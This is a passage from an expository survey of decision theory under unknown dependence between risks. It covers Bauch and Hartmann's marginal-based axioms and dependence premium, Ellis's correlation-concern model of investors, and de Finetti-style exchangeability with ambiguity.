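where the minimum and maximum run over the joint distributions in P, and the weight α(f) lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from act to act. Utility has no upper or lower limit and is unique up to its scale and zero point. The marginals are unique, and so is α(f) for every act that is not neutral.

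The proof starts with constant acts, which are in N. Neutral independence and neutral continuity give the standard conditions for expected utility over lotteries, which yield u. Acts that depend only on fire are also in N. For these acts, neutral dominance is ordinary monotonicity, so Anscombe and Aumann's theorem applies and yields a unique probability of fire. The same argument yields the probability of flood. Every other act in N is a mixture of single-risk acts, and by neutral independence its value is the weighted average of theirs. This average is also its expected utility under any member of P.

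For each remaining act, the proof uses two neutral acts, one below it and one above it. The uninsured owner's act, for example, has utility 1 if the house survives and 0 if it does not. The lower act is the combination of single-risk acts that established the worst case of 0.80 in the previous section, and its utility is 1 minus the number of disasters that strike. It differs from the owner's act only in the state "both", where its utility is −1 instead of 0. The upper act raises the owner's utility in the state "flood only" from 0 to 1. In the best case, a = 0.09, neither disaster strikes alone, so this change leaves the best-case value at 0.90. The upper act is neutral because it is a bet that there will be no fire.

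Neutral dominance implies that the owner's act is at least as good as the lower act and no better than the upper one. Neutral continuity implies that some mixture of the two is as good as the owner's act, and α(f) is the lower act's share of that mixture. An owner who is indifferent between leaving the house uninsured and having an 84% chance of keeping it has α = 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.84.

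The unboundedness axiom requires an outcome that is worse than losing the house by as much as losing the house is worse than keeping it. The axiom is needed because the lower act might not exist without such an outcome.

### How much structure the weight leaves

Because the weight can differ for every act, and any number between the worst and the best case is a weighted average of the two, the formula adds nothing to the statement that V(f) lies between them. The theorem is still testable, since the value of a neutral act must equal its expected utility and the value of any other act must lie within its bounds. For rare risks these bounds can be narrow, as with the 0.80 and 0.90 for the house, but the theorem places almost no restriction on V(f) within them.

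A person's preferences can even plainly violate dominance. Suppose contract A yields utility 1 if fire and flood coincide, contract B yields 2 in that case, and both yield 0 otherwise. The value of A can range from 0 to 0.10 and B's from 0 to 0.20. A person with α(A) = 0 and α(B) = 1 values A at 0.10 and B at 0, and so prefers A although B is never worse. Neutral dominance does not rule this out, because neither contract is neutral.

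Bauch and Hartmann address the problem in their Theorem 3. They treat two acts as equally exposed to dependence if the acts differ only by something neutral, meaning that mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with a suitable neutral act can produce the same result. A bet that both disasters strike and a bet that neither does are equally exposed, because their probabilities are 0.01 + a and 0.81 + a, which differ by 0.80 for every a. If stronger versions of continuity, dominance and independence hold within each group of equally exposed acts, α must be the same throughout the group. Someone who values the bet on both at v must then value the bet on neither at v + 0.80. Under Theorem 1 alone, the same person could value them at 0.10 and 0.80, as if the disasters always coincided for the first bet and never for the second.

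This is a large reduction. With two binary risks, an act's exposure is a single number,

r = u(both) + u(neither) − u(fire only) − u(flood only),

so α becomes a function of r alone, whereas before it could vary with all four utilities. But the objection does not disappear entirely. Contract A has r = 1 and contract B has r = 2, so their weights can still differ, and the violation of dominance survives. To exclude it, one has to assume dominance for all acts or choose a more specific model.

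α can also be misleading as a measure of pessimism. Someone certain that fire and flood are independent would value the bet on both at 0.01. Since the bounds are 0 and 0.10, this gives α = 0.9, which suggests strong pessimism. For the contract that pays after either disaster, the same person has α = 0.1. The two weights reflect only where the value under independence lies between the bounds.

### What the maxmin rule adds

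The maxmin rule satisfies dominance for all acts. Suppose a person follows it with a prior set C. Bauch and Hartmann show that their formula then holds for given marginals if and only if every prior in C has those marginals, that is, when C lies inside P. The case C = P corresponds to α = 1 for every act.

A set C inside P is sufficient, because the lowest value over C cannot fall outside the bounds over P. For the other direction, suppose the probability of fire ranges from 0.05 to 0.15 across C. One act yields utility 0.85 if there is a fire and 0 otherwise, and another yields 0.05 if there is no fire and 0 otherwise. Each has a worst-case value of 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. Mixing them with weights 1/18 and 17/18 yields about 0.0472 whether or not there is a fire, which is more than either act's worst-case value. Both acts depend only on fire, so this violates neutral independence. A person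 with any marginal ambiguity therefore fails the axioms.

With two binary risks, the weight α also takes only two values under the maxmin rule. Let C contain the values of a from 0 to 0.04. Acts that gain when the disasters coincide (r > 0) have their worst case at a = 0, which gives α = 0.9. Acts that lose when they coincide (r < 0) have their worst case at a = 0.04, which gives α = 0.5.

Bauch and Hartmann prove a parallel result for the *smooth model* that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005. In that model, a person assigns probabilities to the possible joint distributions, and the curvature of a second function, applied to each expected utility, represents their aversion to ambiguity. Bauch and Hartmann's formula holds exactly when the person is certain that the true distribution lies in P. The approach to fixing marginals therefore does not depend on the maxmin rule.

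### Subspace Separation

Many people who know the marginals simply multiply them. To characterise this behaviour, Bauch and Hartmann use an axiom called *Subspace Separation*. Let f and g be acts that depend only on one risk, let E be an event about the other risks that the person does not regard as impossible, and let x be any outcome. The axiom is

f ≽ g if and only if (f if E, x otherwise) ≽ (g if E, x otherwise).

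For example, someone who prefers one fire policy to another must keep that preference if both policies apply only in the event of a flood.

By Theorem 2, a person who follows the maxmin rule with a prior set inside P satisfies Subspace Separation if and only if they maximise expected utility under the independent product. In the fire-and-flood case, fire and flood each have probability 0.1, so winning a prize if there is a fire is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the prize. By Subspace Separation, the two remain equally good if each applies only when there is a flood. The 10% chance is then worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the lowest probability of "fire and flood" in C must be 0.01, and no member of C has a negative a. If each applies only when there is no flood, the same reasoning gives a lowest probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "fire only". That probability is 0.09 − a, so no member of C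 has a positive a either, and a must be 0.

Subspace Separation is an axiom about unrelated risks, yet it also eliminates ambiguity. The classical independence axiom would reduce C to a single distribution, but that distribution could have any a. Subspace Separation does more because it applies separately to "flood" and "no flood", and a cautious person fears a different a in each case.

A violation is harder to interpret, because someone who is sure that a = 0.03 violates Subspace Separation while perceiving no ambiguity. One can detect ambiguity by splitting the bet on fire into a bet on "fire and flood" and a bet on "fire only". For anyone with a single distribution, the values of the two parts add up to the value of the whole, whatever the value of a. Under the maxmin rule with C = P, each part is worth 0 but the whole is worth 0.1.

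In the 2025 version, Bauch and Hartmann also give a weaker axiom for groups of risks. It concerns people who already maximise expected utility. For example, an insurer might regard earthquakes as independent of fire and flood but leave open how fire and flood are related. The axiom then holds exactly when the overall distribution is the product of a joint distribution for fire and flood and a distribution for earthquakes.

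### The dependence premium

Consider again the worker who owns shares in their employer. If the worker swaps them for shares with the same distribution of returns in an unrelated firm, each risk taken alone stays the same but the link between job and savings disappears. Bauch and Hartmann call the most that a person would pay for such a change the *dependence premium*. For an act f with money payoffs, it is the amount DP(f) that solves

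expected utility of (f − DP(f)) under the independent product = V(f).

Three people have utility proportional to money, know both marginals and follow the maxmin rule, but they have different prior sets. One act is owning the $500,000 house without insurance. The other is holding the contract that pays $500,000 after either disaster, without owning the house. Under independence, the acts are worth $405,000 and $95,000.

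| Prior set | Value of house | Premium | Value of contract | Premium | Sum of premiums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All a from −0.01 to 0.09 | $400,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 | $50,000 |
| All a from 0.02 to 0.05 | $415,000 | −$10,000 | $70,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Only a = 0.03 | $420,000 | −$15,000 | $80,000 | $15,000 | $0 |

The premium for a policy that covers only fire would be zero in every row, but the premium for the contract is always positive, even for the person with no ambiguity. That person thinks the disasters tend to coincide, and so would gain from independence. A single premium therefore combines a belief about dependence with an aversion to not knowing it. The sum separates them in this example. The house and the contract together yield $500,000 in every state, so beliefs cancel out and the sum equals $500,000 times the width of the range of a.

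If a decision maker maximises expected utility, the prices it would pay for three bets are enough to work out its belief about how two events are related. Bauch and Hartmann describe a bank that holds a country's bonds and buys protection against default from an insurer, but the protection is worthless if the insurer fails as well. To check whether the bank has allowed for this, a central bank can look at what the bank would pay for bets on the country's default, on the insurer's failure and on both. If each bet pays one unit of utility, the value of the bet on both minus the product of the other two values is the entry of the dependence structure for joint failure. If this difference is zero, the bank treats the two failures as independent, which may be a reason to require more capital.

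### Comparing two people

One person is *more dependence averse* than another if, whenever the first finds an act f at least as good as a neutral act g, the second does too. Bauch and Hartmann illustrate this with a worker who can pay for a place in a bonus scheme. The salary depends only on whether the worker keeps the job, but the bonus also requires the firm to succeed.

Suppose the worker keeps the job with probability 0.9 and the firm succeeds with probability 0.5. The scheme offers a bonus of $1,500 and costs $700, which only workers who keep their jobs pay. The expected cost is $630, so a risk-neutral worker should join if the probability that the firm succeeds and the worker keeps the job is at least 0.42. The marginals allow any value from 0.40 to 0.50, and independence gives 0.45. A worker who considers the whole range stays out, while a colleague who considers only values from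 0.43 to 0.47 joins. The first worker is more dependence averse. Under maxmin preferences, one person is more dependence averse than another exactly when both have the same utility function and marginals and the first person's prior set contains the second's. With money payoffs, an equivalent condition is that the first person's dependence premium is at least as high for every act. The three rows of the table above run from most to least dependence averse.

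Because f can itself be neutral, the definition also covers choices between two neutral acts, so the two people must agree on the marginals. An older comparison by Ghirardato and Marinacci uses constant acts as the benchmark and requires agreement only on utility. The stricter definition attributes the whole difference between two people to dependence, but it cannot rank two insurers who put the probability of fire at 0.100 and 0.101, however different their attitudes to dependence are. It also cannot rank two people whose sets overlap without one containing the other.

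The premium is never negative for any act exactly when the person is more dependence averse than someone who believes in independence and maximises expected utility. For the maxmin rule, this means the prior set contains the independent product. If it does, an act's worst-case value over the set cannot exceed its value under independence. If it does not, some act is worth more under every distribution in the set than under independence. For example, the person in the second row of the table dislikes ambiguity, but would have to receive $10,000 before agreeing to make the two threats to the house independent. Requiring that premiums never be negative is therefore a poor general test of dependence aversion, because it presupposes that the person considers independence possible.

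### Independence as a premise

Other theorists use independence between two sources of uncertainty as a starting point. Mongin (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence*, criticises Savage and other Bayesian theorists for having axioms that yield a probability without specifying when two things are independent. For two sources of uncertainty, he finds conditions on preferences that yield both a probability and independence. Grabisch, Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility Through Stochastic Independence*, likewise derive expected utility under a product of two distributions from two axioms that express independence in terms of choices. They aim to avoid the lotteries with known odds in Anscombe and Aumann's framework, and they extend the result to the Choquet rule.

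*About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) gives a simpler version of such axioms. It keeps known odds for one source, say a roulette wheel, and uses that source to measure beliefs about the other, say fire. If red and black are equally good bets, "fire and red" must be as good a bet as "fire and black". If fire is as good a bet as a given tenth of the wheel, the two bets must remain equally good when both also require another event on the wheel that is independent of that tenth. Both conditions resemble Subspace Separation and would be unreasonable for someone who suspected a link between the wheel and the fire.

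Bauch and Hartmann's model makes the same assumption, though less visibly. An Anscombe–Aumann act specifies the odds of its lottery in each state, so the coin that chooses between a fire policy and a flood policy lands heads half the time whether or not there is a fire. Although the theory is about unknown dependence, it therefore takes the dependence between the coin and the risks as known. This is hard to object to for an actual coin, but it would matter if it were unclear how the randomising device was related to the risks.

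In *Discounted Subjective Expected Utility in continuous time*, Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2026) call the notions of independence that Vergopoulos had used with Grabisch and Monet "somewhat unnatural" and think they may weaken the theory's claim to describe rational choice. They replace the second source of uncertainty with time. The probability of an event then follows from how long a guaranteed income would have to last to be as good as a permanent income that depends on the event. The criticism applies less to Bauch and Hartmann, who do not present Subspace Separation as a requirement of rationality. Their Theorem 1 does not use it, and in their model a person who violates it may simply know that fires and floods are related.

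## Axioms for an investor who doubts how assets move together

Bauch and Hartmann start from a list of risks and treat their combinations as the states. This works for fires and floods, but people can also be unsure about a connection that is in fact fixed. A temperature of 30 °C is the same as 86 °F, so tomorrow cannot be warmer than 30 °C and cooler than 86 °F. Someone who does not know the conversion may still think this possible. Treating the two readings as separate risks would require knowing how that person ranks bets on impossible events. The economist Andrew Ellis avoids this in *Correlation concern* (2025) by starting from assets that people can actually hold and inferring from their choices which combinations of outcomes they consider possible.

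### Two bets on tomorrow's temperature

Ellis imagines a *Celsius bet*, which pays $100 if tomorrow's high is below 30 °C, and a *Fahrenheit bet*, which pays $100 if it is at least 86 °F. Exactly one of them will win, because 30 °C is the same temperature as 86 °F. A person can choose either $100 for certain or both bets.

In another choice, the person is offered a single bet that pays $100 below 30 °C and loses $100 otherwise. The alternative is a *long–short pair*, which combines the Celsius bet with a short position in the Fahrenheit bet. The short position loses $100 if the Fahrenheit bet wins. In each choice, the two options always yield the same amount. Ellis thinks someone who is unsure of the conversion could still reasonably prefer the simpler option both times.

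Suppose the person gives each bet a probability of 0.5, and let r be the probability they give to both bets winning. The probability that neither wins must then also be r:

| | Both win | Only Celsius | Only Fahrenheit | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | r | 0.5 − r | 0.5 − r | r |
| **Both bets** | $200 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| **Long–short pair** | $0 | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

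The true value of r is 0. If the person believes that r is positive, holding both bets looks riskier than a certain $100, because the total might be $200 or nothing. The long–short pair looks safer than the single bet, because the gain and the loss might cancel. A risk-averse person who believes in one positive value of r therefore prefers the simple option in the first choice and the complicated one in the second. No single value of r makes a risk-averse person strictly prefer the simple option both times.

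### Portfolios as lists of assets

The framework comes from Ellis and Piccione (2017), *Correlation misperception in choice*. In the standard theory, a portfolio is an act, so only its total in each state matters. Ellis and Piccione instead describe a portfolio as a list of assets in which order doesn't matter and repetitions are allowed. Each asset yields an amount of money in each state, and the portfolio yields the sum. The states represent the true connections between assets, which the theorist knows but the person may not. Two assets that yield the same in every state can still be different assets, for instance if one is described in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit.

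This makes misunderstandings observable. Without transaction costs, an S&P 500 index fund always yields the same as the underlying shares held in the right proportions. Anyone who strictly prefers one to the other violates monotonicity, and Ellis and Piccione take this as evidence that the person misperceives how the shares are related.

People could violate monotonicity for other reasons, so Ellis and Piccione replace it with *Weak Monotonicity*, which allows only violations that misperceived dependence can explain. An assignment gives each asset one of the amounts it could yield on its own, and the same amounts apply to both portfolios. If one portfolio is at least as good as the other under every assignment, the person must find it at least as good overall. The person must therefore prefer $100 to a portfolio of two assets that pay $49 and $50 for certain. But the two temperature bets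 could total $200, $100 or nothing, so the axiom does not rank them against $100.

The investor also ranks lotteries over portfolios. Unlike in an Anscombe–Aumann act, the lottery is resolved first and determines which portfolio the investor receives. If the theorist instead mixed portfolios state by state, they would have to decide which single asset each mixture was equivalent to, and so assume in advance something about how the investor thinks the assets are related.

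Ellis and Piccione prove that preferences satisfy weak order, continuity, the classical independence axiom and Weak Monotonicity if and only if the person maximises expected utility under one joint distribution on an enlarged state space. This space has a copy of the original states for every asset. For the temperature bets, each point in it is a pair of temperatures, one for each bet, which may differ. A further axiom, *Simple Monotonicity*, requires the person to be indifferent between single assets that yield the same in every state. Under this axiom, the person has the same marginal beliefs about every copy and can misperceive only the dependence between copies.

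An investor who is told that an index fund is identical to the portfolio of shares it holds should become indifferent between the two. Ellis and Piccione's model can represent this only by changing the investor's beliefs about the joint returns of the shares, even if the investor has learned nothing else about how the shares are related.

### Mispriced debt

A wrong belief about dependence can matter even to a risk-neutral investor. Ellis and Piccione's example is the *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO, a pool of debts whose returns the issuer can divide among investors. Suppose a pool contains two bonds that each pay $50 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The issuer creates a senior tranche, which receives the first $50, and a junior tranche, which receives the rest. Their expected payments are:

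| | Bonds default together | Bonds default independently |
|---|---|---|
| **Senior tranche** | $45.00 | $49.50 |
| **Junior tranche** | $45.00 | $40.50 |
| **Whole pool** | $90.00 | $90.00 |

The whole pool is dependence-neutral for a risk-neutral investor, but the tranches are not. If the bonds always default together, a trader who thinks they are independent overvalues the senior tranche by $4.50 and undervalues the junior one by the same amount. A bank can profit by selling the senior tranche to this trader and keeping the junior one. It can also pool junior tranches from several CDOs and divide that pool into new tranches, and the trader will overvalue the new senior tranche too. For pools of identical assets, the errors grow with the number of assets and shrink as the trader gives more weight to the true joint distribution.

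### Recognising that one might be wrong

Ellis and Piccione's trader can be wrong about dependence but has no doubts about it. Suppose one portfolio holds both temperature bets and another holds the long–short pair plus a certain $100. If the bets win or lose together, the first pays $200 or nothing and the second pays $100. If only one bet wins, the first pays $100 and the second pays $200 or nothing. A coin toss between the portfolios therefore gives a 25% chance of $200, a 50% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of nothing, whatever the value of r.

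Ellis and Piccione use an example of this kind to show what their independence axiom excludes. Someone who knows they do not understand the connection might be indifferent between the two portfolios but strictly prefer the coin toss, which removes the doubt. Under the axiom, the coin toss must be exactly as good as either portfolio.

Ellis therefore weakens the axiom. In the 2021 version of the paper, the replacement is *Negative Uncorrelated Independence*. For all lotteries p, q and r over portfolios and every α greater than 0 and at most 1:

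if p ≽ q and q involves only single assets, then αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

Suppose an investor finds a portfolio of shares at least as good as an index fund, even though only the portfolio involves doubt about dependence. Mixing each option with r may introduce this kind of doubt to the fund and may hedge the doubt about the portfolio. Neither effect is a reason to switch to the fund. The axiom does not apply when the less preferred option is itself a portfolio of several assets, because r might hedge that option instead.

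Gilboa and Schmeidler needed a separate axiom of uncertainty aversion, but here it follows from the other axioms. Suppose portfolios p and q are both as good as a certain amount x. Since p ≽ x, mixing both sides with q gives ½p + ½q ≽ ½x + ½q. Since q ≽ x, mixing both sides with x gives ½q + ½x ≽ x. A coin toss between p and q is therefore at least as good as either portfolio.

### The representation and its proof

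Ellis's other axioms are weak order, continuity, Weak Monotonicity and a stronger form of Simple Monotonicity. Under the stronger form, a single asset that yields at least as much as another in every state is at least as good, and it is strictly better if it yields more in every state. Ellis proves that the five axioms hold if and only if there are a continuous, increasing utility function u, a probability distribution μ on the true states, and a prior set Π on the enlarged state space, such that a portfolio of assets a₁, …, aₙ has the value

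V = min over π in Π of E_π[u(a₁(ω₁) + … + aₙ(ωₙ))].

Here ωᵢ is the state in asset aᵢ's own copy. Every π in Π gives each asset on its own the same expected utility as μ does, so there is no marginal ambiguity. For a lottery over portfolios, the person averages expected utility across the portfolios before taking the minimum. The same worst-case joint distribution therefore applies to the whole lottery, which is why a coin toss between portfolios can hedge. If Π contains only one distribution, the result is Ellis and Piccione's model with consistent marginals.

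The proof begins with lotteries over single assets, for which the axioms imply ordinary independence, so Anscombe and Aumann's method yields u and μ. Next, Ellis represents every lottery over portfolios as a list of utilities, one for each point in the enlarged state space. By Weak Monotonicity, one lottery is at least as good as another if its utility is at least as high at every point, so only this list matters for the person's choice. Every lottery over portfolios is also exactly as good as some lottery over money, and the expected utility of the money lottery serves as the value of the portfolio lottery.

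Negative Uncorrelated Independence then implies that the value of an average of two lists is at least the average of their values, with equality if one of the lists comes from single assets. This is nearly enough to apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's argument, but some lists do not correspond to any lottery over portfolios. Ellis gives each of these the highest value among the lists below it that do correspond to a lottery or are scaled versions of ones that do. The extended function is the minimum of a family of linear functions, which Ellis chooses so that they all agree on single assets. These linear functions give the distributions in Π.

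The result does not quite imply the two choices that motivated it. Suppose a risk-averse person allows r to be anything from 0 to 0.1. The worst case for holding both temperature bets is r = 0.1, so the person strictly prefers $100. But the worst case for the long–short pair is r = 0, the true value, so the person is indifferent between the pair and the single bet. No value of r can make the pair worse, because r cannot be negative.

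Both strict preferences are possible when the true dependence is not at an extreme. Suppose two shares each pay $100 or nothing with equal probability and are independent, so both pay with probability 0.25. An investor whose utility is the square root of money considers any value of this probability from 0.2 to 0.3 possible. The investor values a fund that pays the sum of the two shares the same as a certain $73, but values the shares held separately at only $68. The same two values apply when the fund instead pays $100 plus the first share minus the second, so the investor prefers the fund to the separate positions in both cases.

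Ellis's 2020 presentation of the theory also includes a version that keeps the full independence axiom and gives up completeness. The person then prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in Π. In the example with two shares, the investor could not rank either fund against its separate positions. This version may describe hesitation better than the maxmin rule, but it does not determine what the investor will buy.

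### When the truth or independence is in the set

Ellis obtains more specific models by grouping assets into *understanding classes*. The person knows how the assets within a class are related, so these assets share one copy of the states. Bets on the temperature in Celsius might form one class and bets in Fahrenheit another. The classes can overlap. For example, someone who knows only that 0 °C equals 32 °F can put a bet on freezing weather in both. Under additional conditions, the person's choices reveal the classes and, for most utility functions, the set of priors.

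Under the axiom *Complexity Aversion*, a person weakly prefers a simple option to a complicated one that is no better. If a lottery over single assets is at least as good as a lottery over portfolios in every true state, the person must find the single-asset lottery at least as good overall. An investor who satisfies the axiom never strictly prefers the 500 shares to the index fund. Ellis proves that, with finitely many classes and a utility function that is not a polynomial, the axiom holds exactly when the true joint distribution is in Π.

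If the truth is in Π, the worst-case value of a portfolio cannot exceed its true expected utility, which is the value of the equivalent fund. To prove the converse, Ellis uses combinations that misperception makes more attractive, like the long–short pair. Complexity Aversion requires that the person not strictly prefer them to the equivalent single asset, so the worst-case distribution must give zero probability to disagreement between the copies of the states. Ellis then uses a lottery over enough of these combinations to show that a single distribution in Π rules out every disagreement.

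Someone with a single belief satisfies Complexity Aversion only if the belief is correct. *Caution in the Face of Complexity*, by de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues, argues more generally that people undervalue complex options in a way that beliefs and expected utility cannot explain, and connects this to ambiguity aversion.

Ellis's investor may doubt how loans move together when they are listed separately, but has no such doubt when the same loans are sold as one asset, however many there are. A bank could therefore remove the doubt by repackaging the loans. Ellis has to start from a given list of assets that people regard as single, just as Bauch and Hartmann have to start from a given list of risks.

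Ellis's other special case describes people who start by assuming independence but realise that this might be wrong. Suppose two bonds from different understanding classes are each as good as a 90% chance of $50. If the bonds were independent, holding both would give $100 with probability 0.81, $50 with probability 0.18 and nothing with probability 0.01. Under *Default to Independence*, a lottery with these known probabilities must be at least as good as holding both bonds, and so must lotteries over several such pairs. For a risk-averse person with two understanding classes, the axiom holds exactly when the independent product is in Π. Bauch and Hartmann found the same condition for a dependence premium that is never negative.

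Ellis defends independence as a starting point because it maximises entropy given the marginals, and so relies least on information the person is unsure about. But it can be a poor guess when a connection is fixed. For the temperature bets, independence would mean r = 0.25, but the true value is r = 0. A prior set with r from 0 to 0.1 satisfies only Complexity Aversion, one from 0.1 to 0.3 satisfies only Default to Independence, and one from 0 to 0.3 satisfies both.

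### Prices at which the investor does not trade

Ellis applies the theory to an economy with one representative investor and two states, A and B. Asset α pays 1 in state A, while β and β′ both pay 1 in state B. A safe asset pays 1 in either state and has a price of 1. The investor owns some α, β and the safe asset but no β′. The investor understands how α and β are related but not how β′ is related to either.

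Let μ be the probability of state A, and let w_A and w_B be the investor's wealth in the two states. Let r be the probability that β′ pays when α does. The truth is r = 0, but the investor considers every value from r₁ to r₂. A small amount of β′ adds to wealth w_A with probability r and to wealth w_B with probability 1 − μ − r. Dividing its marginal utility by that of the safe asset gives the price at which an investor who was sure of r would neither buy nor sell:

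price(r) = [r · u′(w_A) + (1 − μ − r) · u′(w_B)] / [μ · u′(w_A) + (1 − μ) · u′(w_B)].

Suppose the states are equally likely, wealth is 2 in state A and 4 in state B, and utility is logarithmic, so that u′(w) = 1/w. The formula becomes 1/3 + 2r/3. If r can be anything from 0 to 0.25, the prices range from 0.33 to 0.50.

An investor considering buying β′ fears that it will pay only in state B, when the investor is already rich, and so would pay at most 0.33. If considering shorting it, the investor fears having to make payments in state A, when poor, and so would want at least 0.50. At any price in between, the investor does not trade β′. All these prices are compatible with equilibrium, which requires the investor, as the only trader, to be content with holding no β′.

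The price of β is 0.33. If β′ costs 0.45, anyone who understood that the two assets are equivalent could sell β′, buy β and keep 0.12 per unit without risk. The investor doesn't make this trade because, as far as they know, they might have to pay out on β′ when β yields nothing.

In this example, an investor who is certain that r = 0.1, even if mistaken, would price β′ at exactly 0.40. This differs from the price of β, but there is no range of prices at which the investor would not trade. Such a range appears only when the investor considers more than one value of r, and it widens as those values get further apart. It disappears if wealth is the same in both states, because a small payment is then equally useful in either.

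James Dow and Sérgio Werlang, and later Epstein and Tan Wang, had already found that ambiguity can produce a range of prices at which no trade occurs. In Ellis's example, this range appears for almost any endowment, as long as the investor understands the connections between the assets they own. Ellis suggests that this could help explain why people invest too little abroad or stay out of the stock market. The example shows that doubt about dependence is enough to produce such behaviour, but it doesn't establish that doubt as the cause, since marginal ambiguity about foreign shares could also keep investors away.

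When the risks are easy to list, economists can model the doubt more directly. *Correlation Ambiguity, Diversification Fragility, and Insurance Pricing* (2026) considers an insurer that knows the distributions of its underwriting surplus and its financial returns but knows only an interval that contains their correlation. If its underwriting is fixed, widening the interval around the same midpoint never increases the size of its financial investment. The doubt also affects how much insurance it offers, and therefore the price customers pay.

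### Doubt and neglect

In a 2020 presentation, Ellis suggested that the model with a single belief suits people who do not realise that dependence is uncertain, and the model with a set of priors suits people who do. His example is the market for mortgage-backed securities, where more than $600 billion was securitised per year before 2007 and less than $20 billion was issued per year after 2008. Investors suddenly realising that dependence was uncertain could explain this fall, but they also had many other reasons to avoid mortgages after the crisis.

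People can also neglect dependence when their beliefs about it are correct. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study people who know the joint distribution but do not necessarily use it. The theory takes as given the dimensions of each alternative, such as incomes from different sources. A person treats the dependence between two dimensions as irrelevant if they are indifferent between any two lotteries that differ only in how those dimensions are related, given the outcomes of all the others. Someone who evaluates each source of income separately and then combines the results treats all dependence as irrelevant.

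The two temperature portfolios from the coin-toss example show how these attitudes differ. Suppose four people have utility equal to the square root of money. The person in doubt considers every r from 0 to 0.5. The person who evaluates separately adds up the expected utilities of two sources, each of which pays $100 or nothing. The table gives the certain total that each person finds exactly as good, divided equally between the two sources in the last row:

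| Person | Both bets (always $100) | Long–short pair plus $100 ($200 or $0) | Coin toss between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Understands the connection** | $100 | $50 | $73 |
| **Believes in independence** | $73 | $73 | $73 |
| **Doubts the connection** | $50 | $50 | $73 |
| **Evaluates separately** | $50 | $50 | $50 |

The last two people value the portfolios equally, but only the person in doubt gains from the coin toss. The person who evaluates each source separately has no doubt to hedge, and would even accept a certain $30 from each source instead of the two bets, giving up $100 for $60. Ellis and David Freeman found that this separate evaluation, called *narrow bracketing*, best described most of their experimental subjects.

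Ke and Zhang also allow intermediate cases, in which a person groups sources of income into brackets, evaluates the risk within each bracket jointly and then combines the results. They show that coarser brackets make it easier to avoid a dominated option. Finer brackets can strengthen a preference for receiving the same total income from one source instead of several.

However, someone may prefer the coin toss for reasons other than doubt about dependence. Ke and Zhang describe a policymaker with two available policies. One makes two generations both rich or both poor, with equal probability, and the other makes exactly one of them rich. Tossing a coin to choose between the policies makes the generations' wealth independent. Even though every probability is known, the policymaker may strictly prefer the coin toss to either policy because the children's prospects then no longer depend on their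 parents' wealth.

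## Models of repeated experiments that may be related

Unlike Bauch and Hartmann's insurer and Ellis's investor, a player facing Epstein and Halevy's two urns doesn't know how likely each risk is on its own. The player has the same information about each urn, and so has no reason to prefer betting on one of them, but the urns may still have different contents, and their contents may be related. Economists call repeated random events of this kind *experiments*, whether they are draws from urns, growth rates of countries or returns on shares. Models of this situation build on a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937.

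### De Finetti's theorem

Consider an infinite sequence of urns, with one draw from each. A joint distribution P is *exchangeable* if reordering any finite number of the urns leaves all probabilities unchanged. For example, "red from urn 1 and black from urn 2" is then as likely as "black from urn 1 and red from urn 2". De Finetti's theorem, which Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, take as their starting point, states that P is exchangeable if and only if

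P = ∫ (ℓ ⊗ ℓ ⊗ …) dμ(ℓ)

for some probability distribution μ, which P determines uniquely. Here ℓ is a distribution for one experiment, and the term in brackets is the independent product in which every experiment has that distribution. With red and black balls, ℓ is just the chance p of drawing red. The person therefore acts as if every urn had the same unknown proportion p of red balls and the draws were independent given p. The distribution μ describes the person's beliefs about p.

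Suppose two urns have the same proportion p of red balls, and p is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Each urn then yields red with probability 0.5, but both do so with probability ½(0.04 + 0.64) = 0.34, rather than the 0.25 that independence would give. A red ball from urn 1 makes it more likely that p is 0.8, which raises the probability of red from urn 2 to 0.68. More generally, the covariance between two draws equals the variance of p, so it is never negative.

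The theorem requires an infinite sequence. With only two urns, a person could be certain that exactly one ball will be red and consider either order equally likely. This belief is exchangeable, but no common p can produce it. It also cannot extend to a third urn, since two of any three balls must have the same colour. If there are 100 urns and exactly 50 will yield red, two given urns match with probability 49/99, which is already close to one half. Epstein and Seo (2014) point out in *De Finetti meets Ellsberg* that there can still be few actual experiments, as long as the person regards them as part of an infinite sequence to which the same axioms apply.

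The statistician Peter Walley distinguished symmetric evidence about several experiments from evidence that the experiments are alike. Exchangeability looks like a modest assumption for someone who has the same information about every urn. With a single probability distribution, though, it leads from symmetric evidence to treating the urns as alike, because de Finetti's theorem then gives every urn the same p.

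In their 2010 paper, Epstein and Seo illustrate the difference with a coin that different people toss. The coin's bias stays the same, but each person's technique may also affect the outcome in a way the bettor does not understand. They also mention a criticism of research on economic growth. This research usually adjusts for known differences between countries and then applies the same statistical model to all of them. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf object that theories of growth are too open-ended for anyone to adjust for every possible difference.

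Symmetric evidence implies much less with a set of priors than with a single prior. A person who follows the maxmin rule is indifferent to reordering the urns exactly when reordering any prior in the set produces another prior in the set. The individual priors need not be exchangeable. The set can include a prior under which red is more likely from urn 1 and black is more likely from urn 2, as long as it also includes the same prior with the urns swapped.

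### Doubt about a common composition

The simplest way to add ambiguity to de Finetti's model is to keep the common p and replace μ with a set of distributions. Epstein and Seo derive this model from an axiom called *Strong Exchangeability*, which requires a mixture of an act and a reordered version of that act to be exactly as good as the original act.

One bet wins if the ball from urn 1 is red and the ball from urn 2 is black, and a second bet wins if the colors are reversed. Someone who suspects that one urn favors red and the other black, but does not know which is which, may strictly prefer a coin toss between the bets to either bet. Strong Exchangeability rules out this preference.

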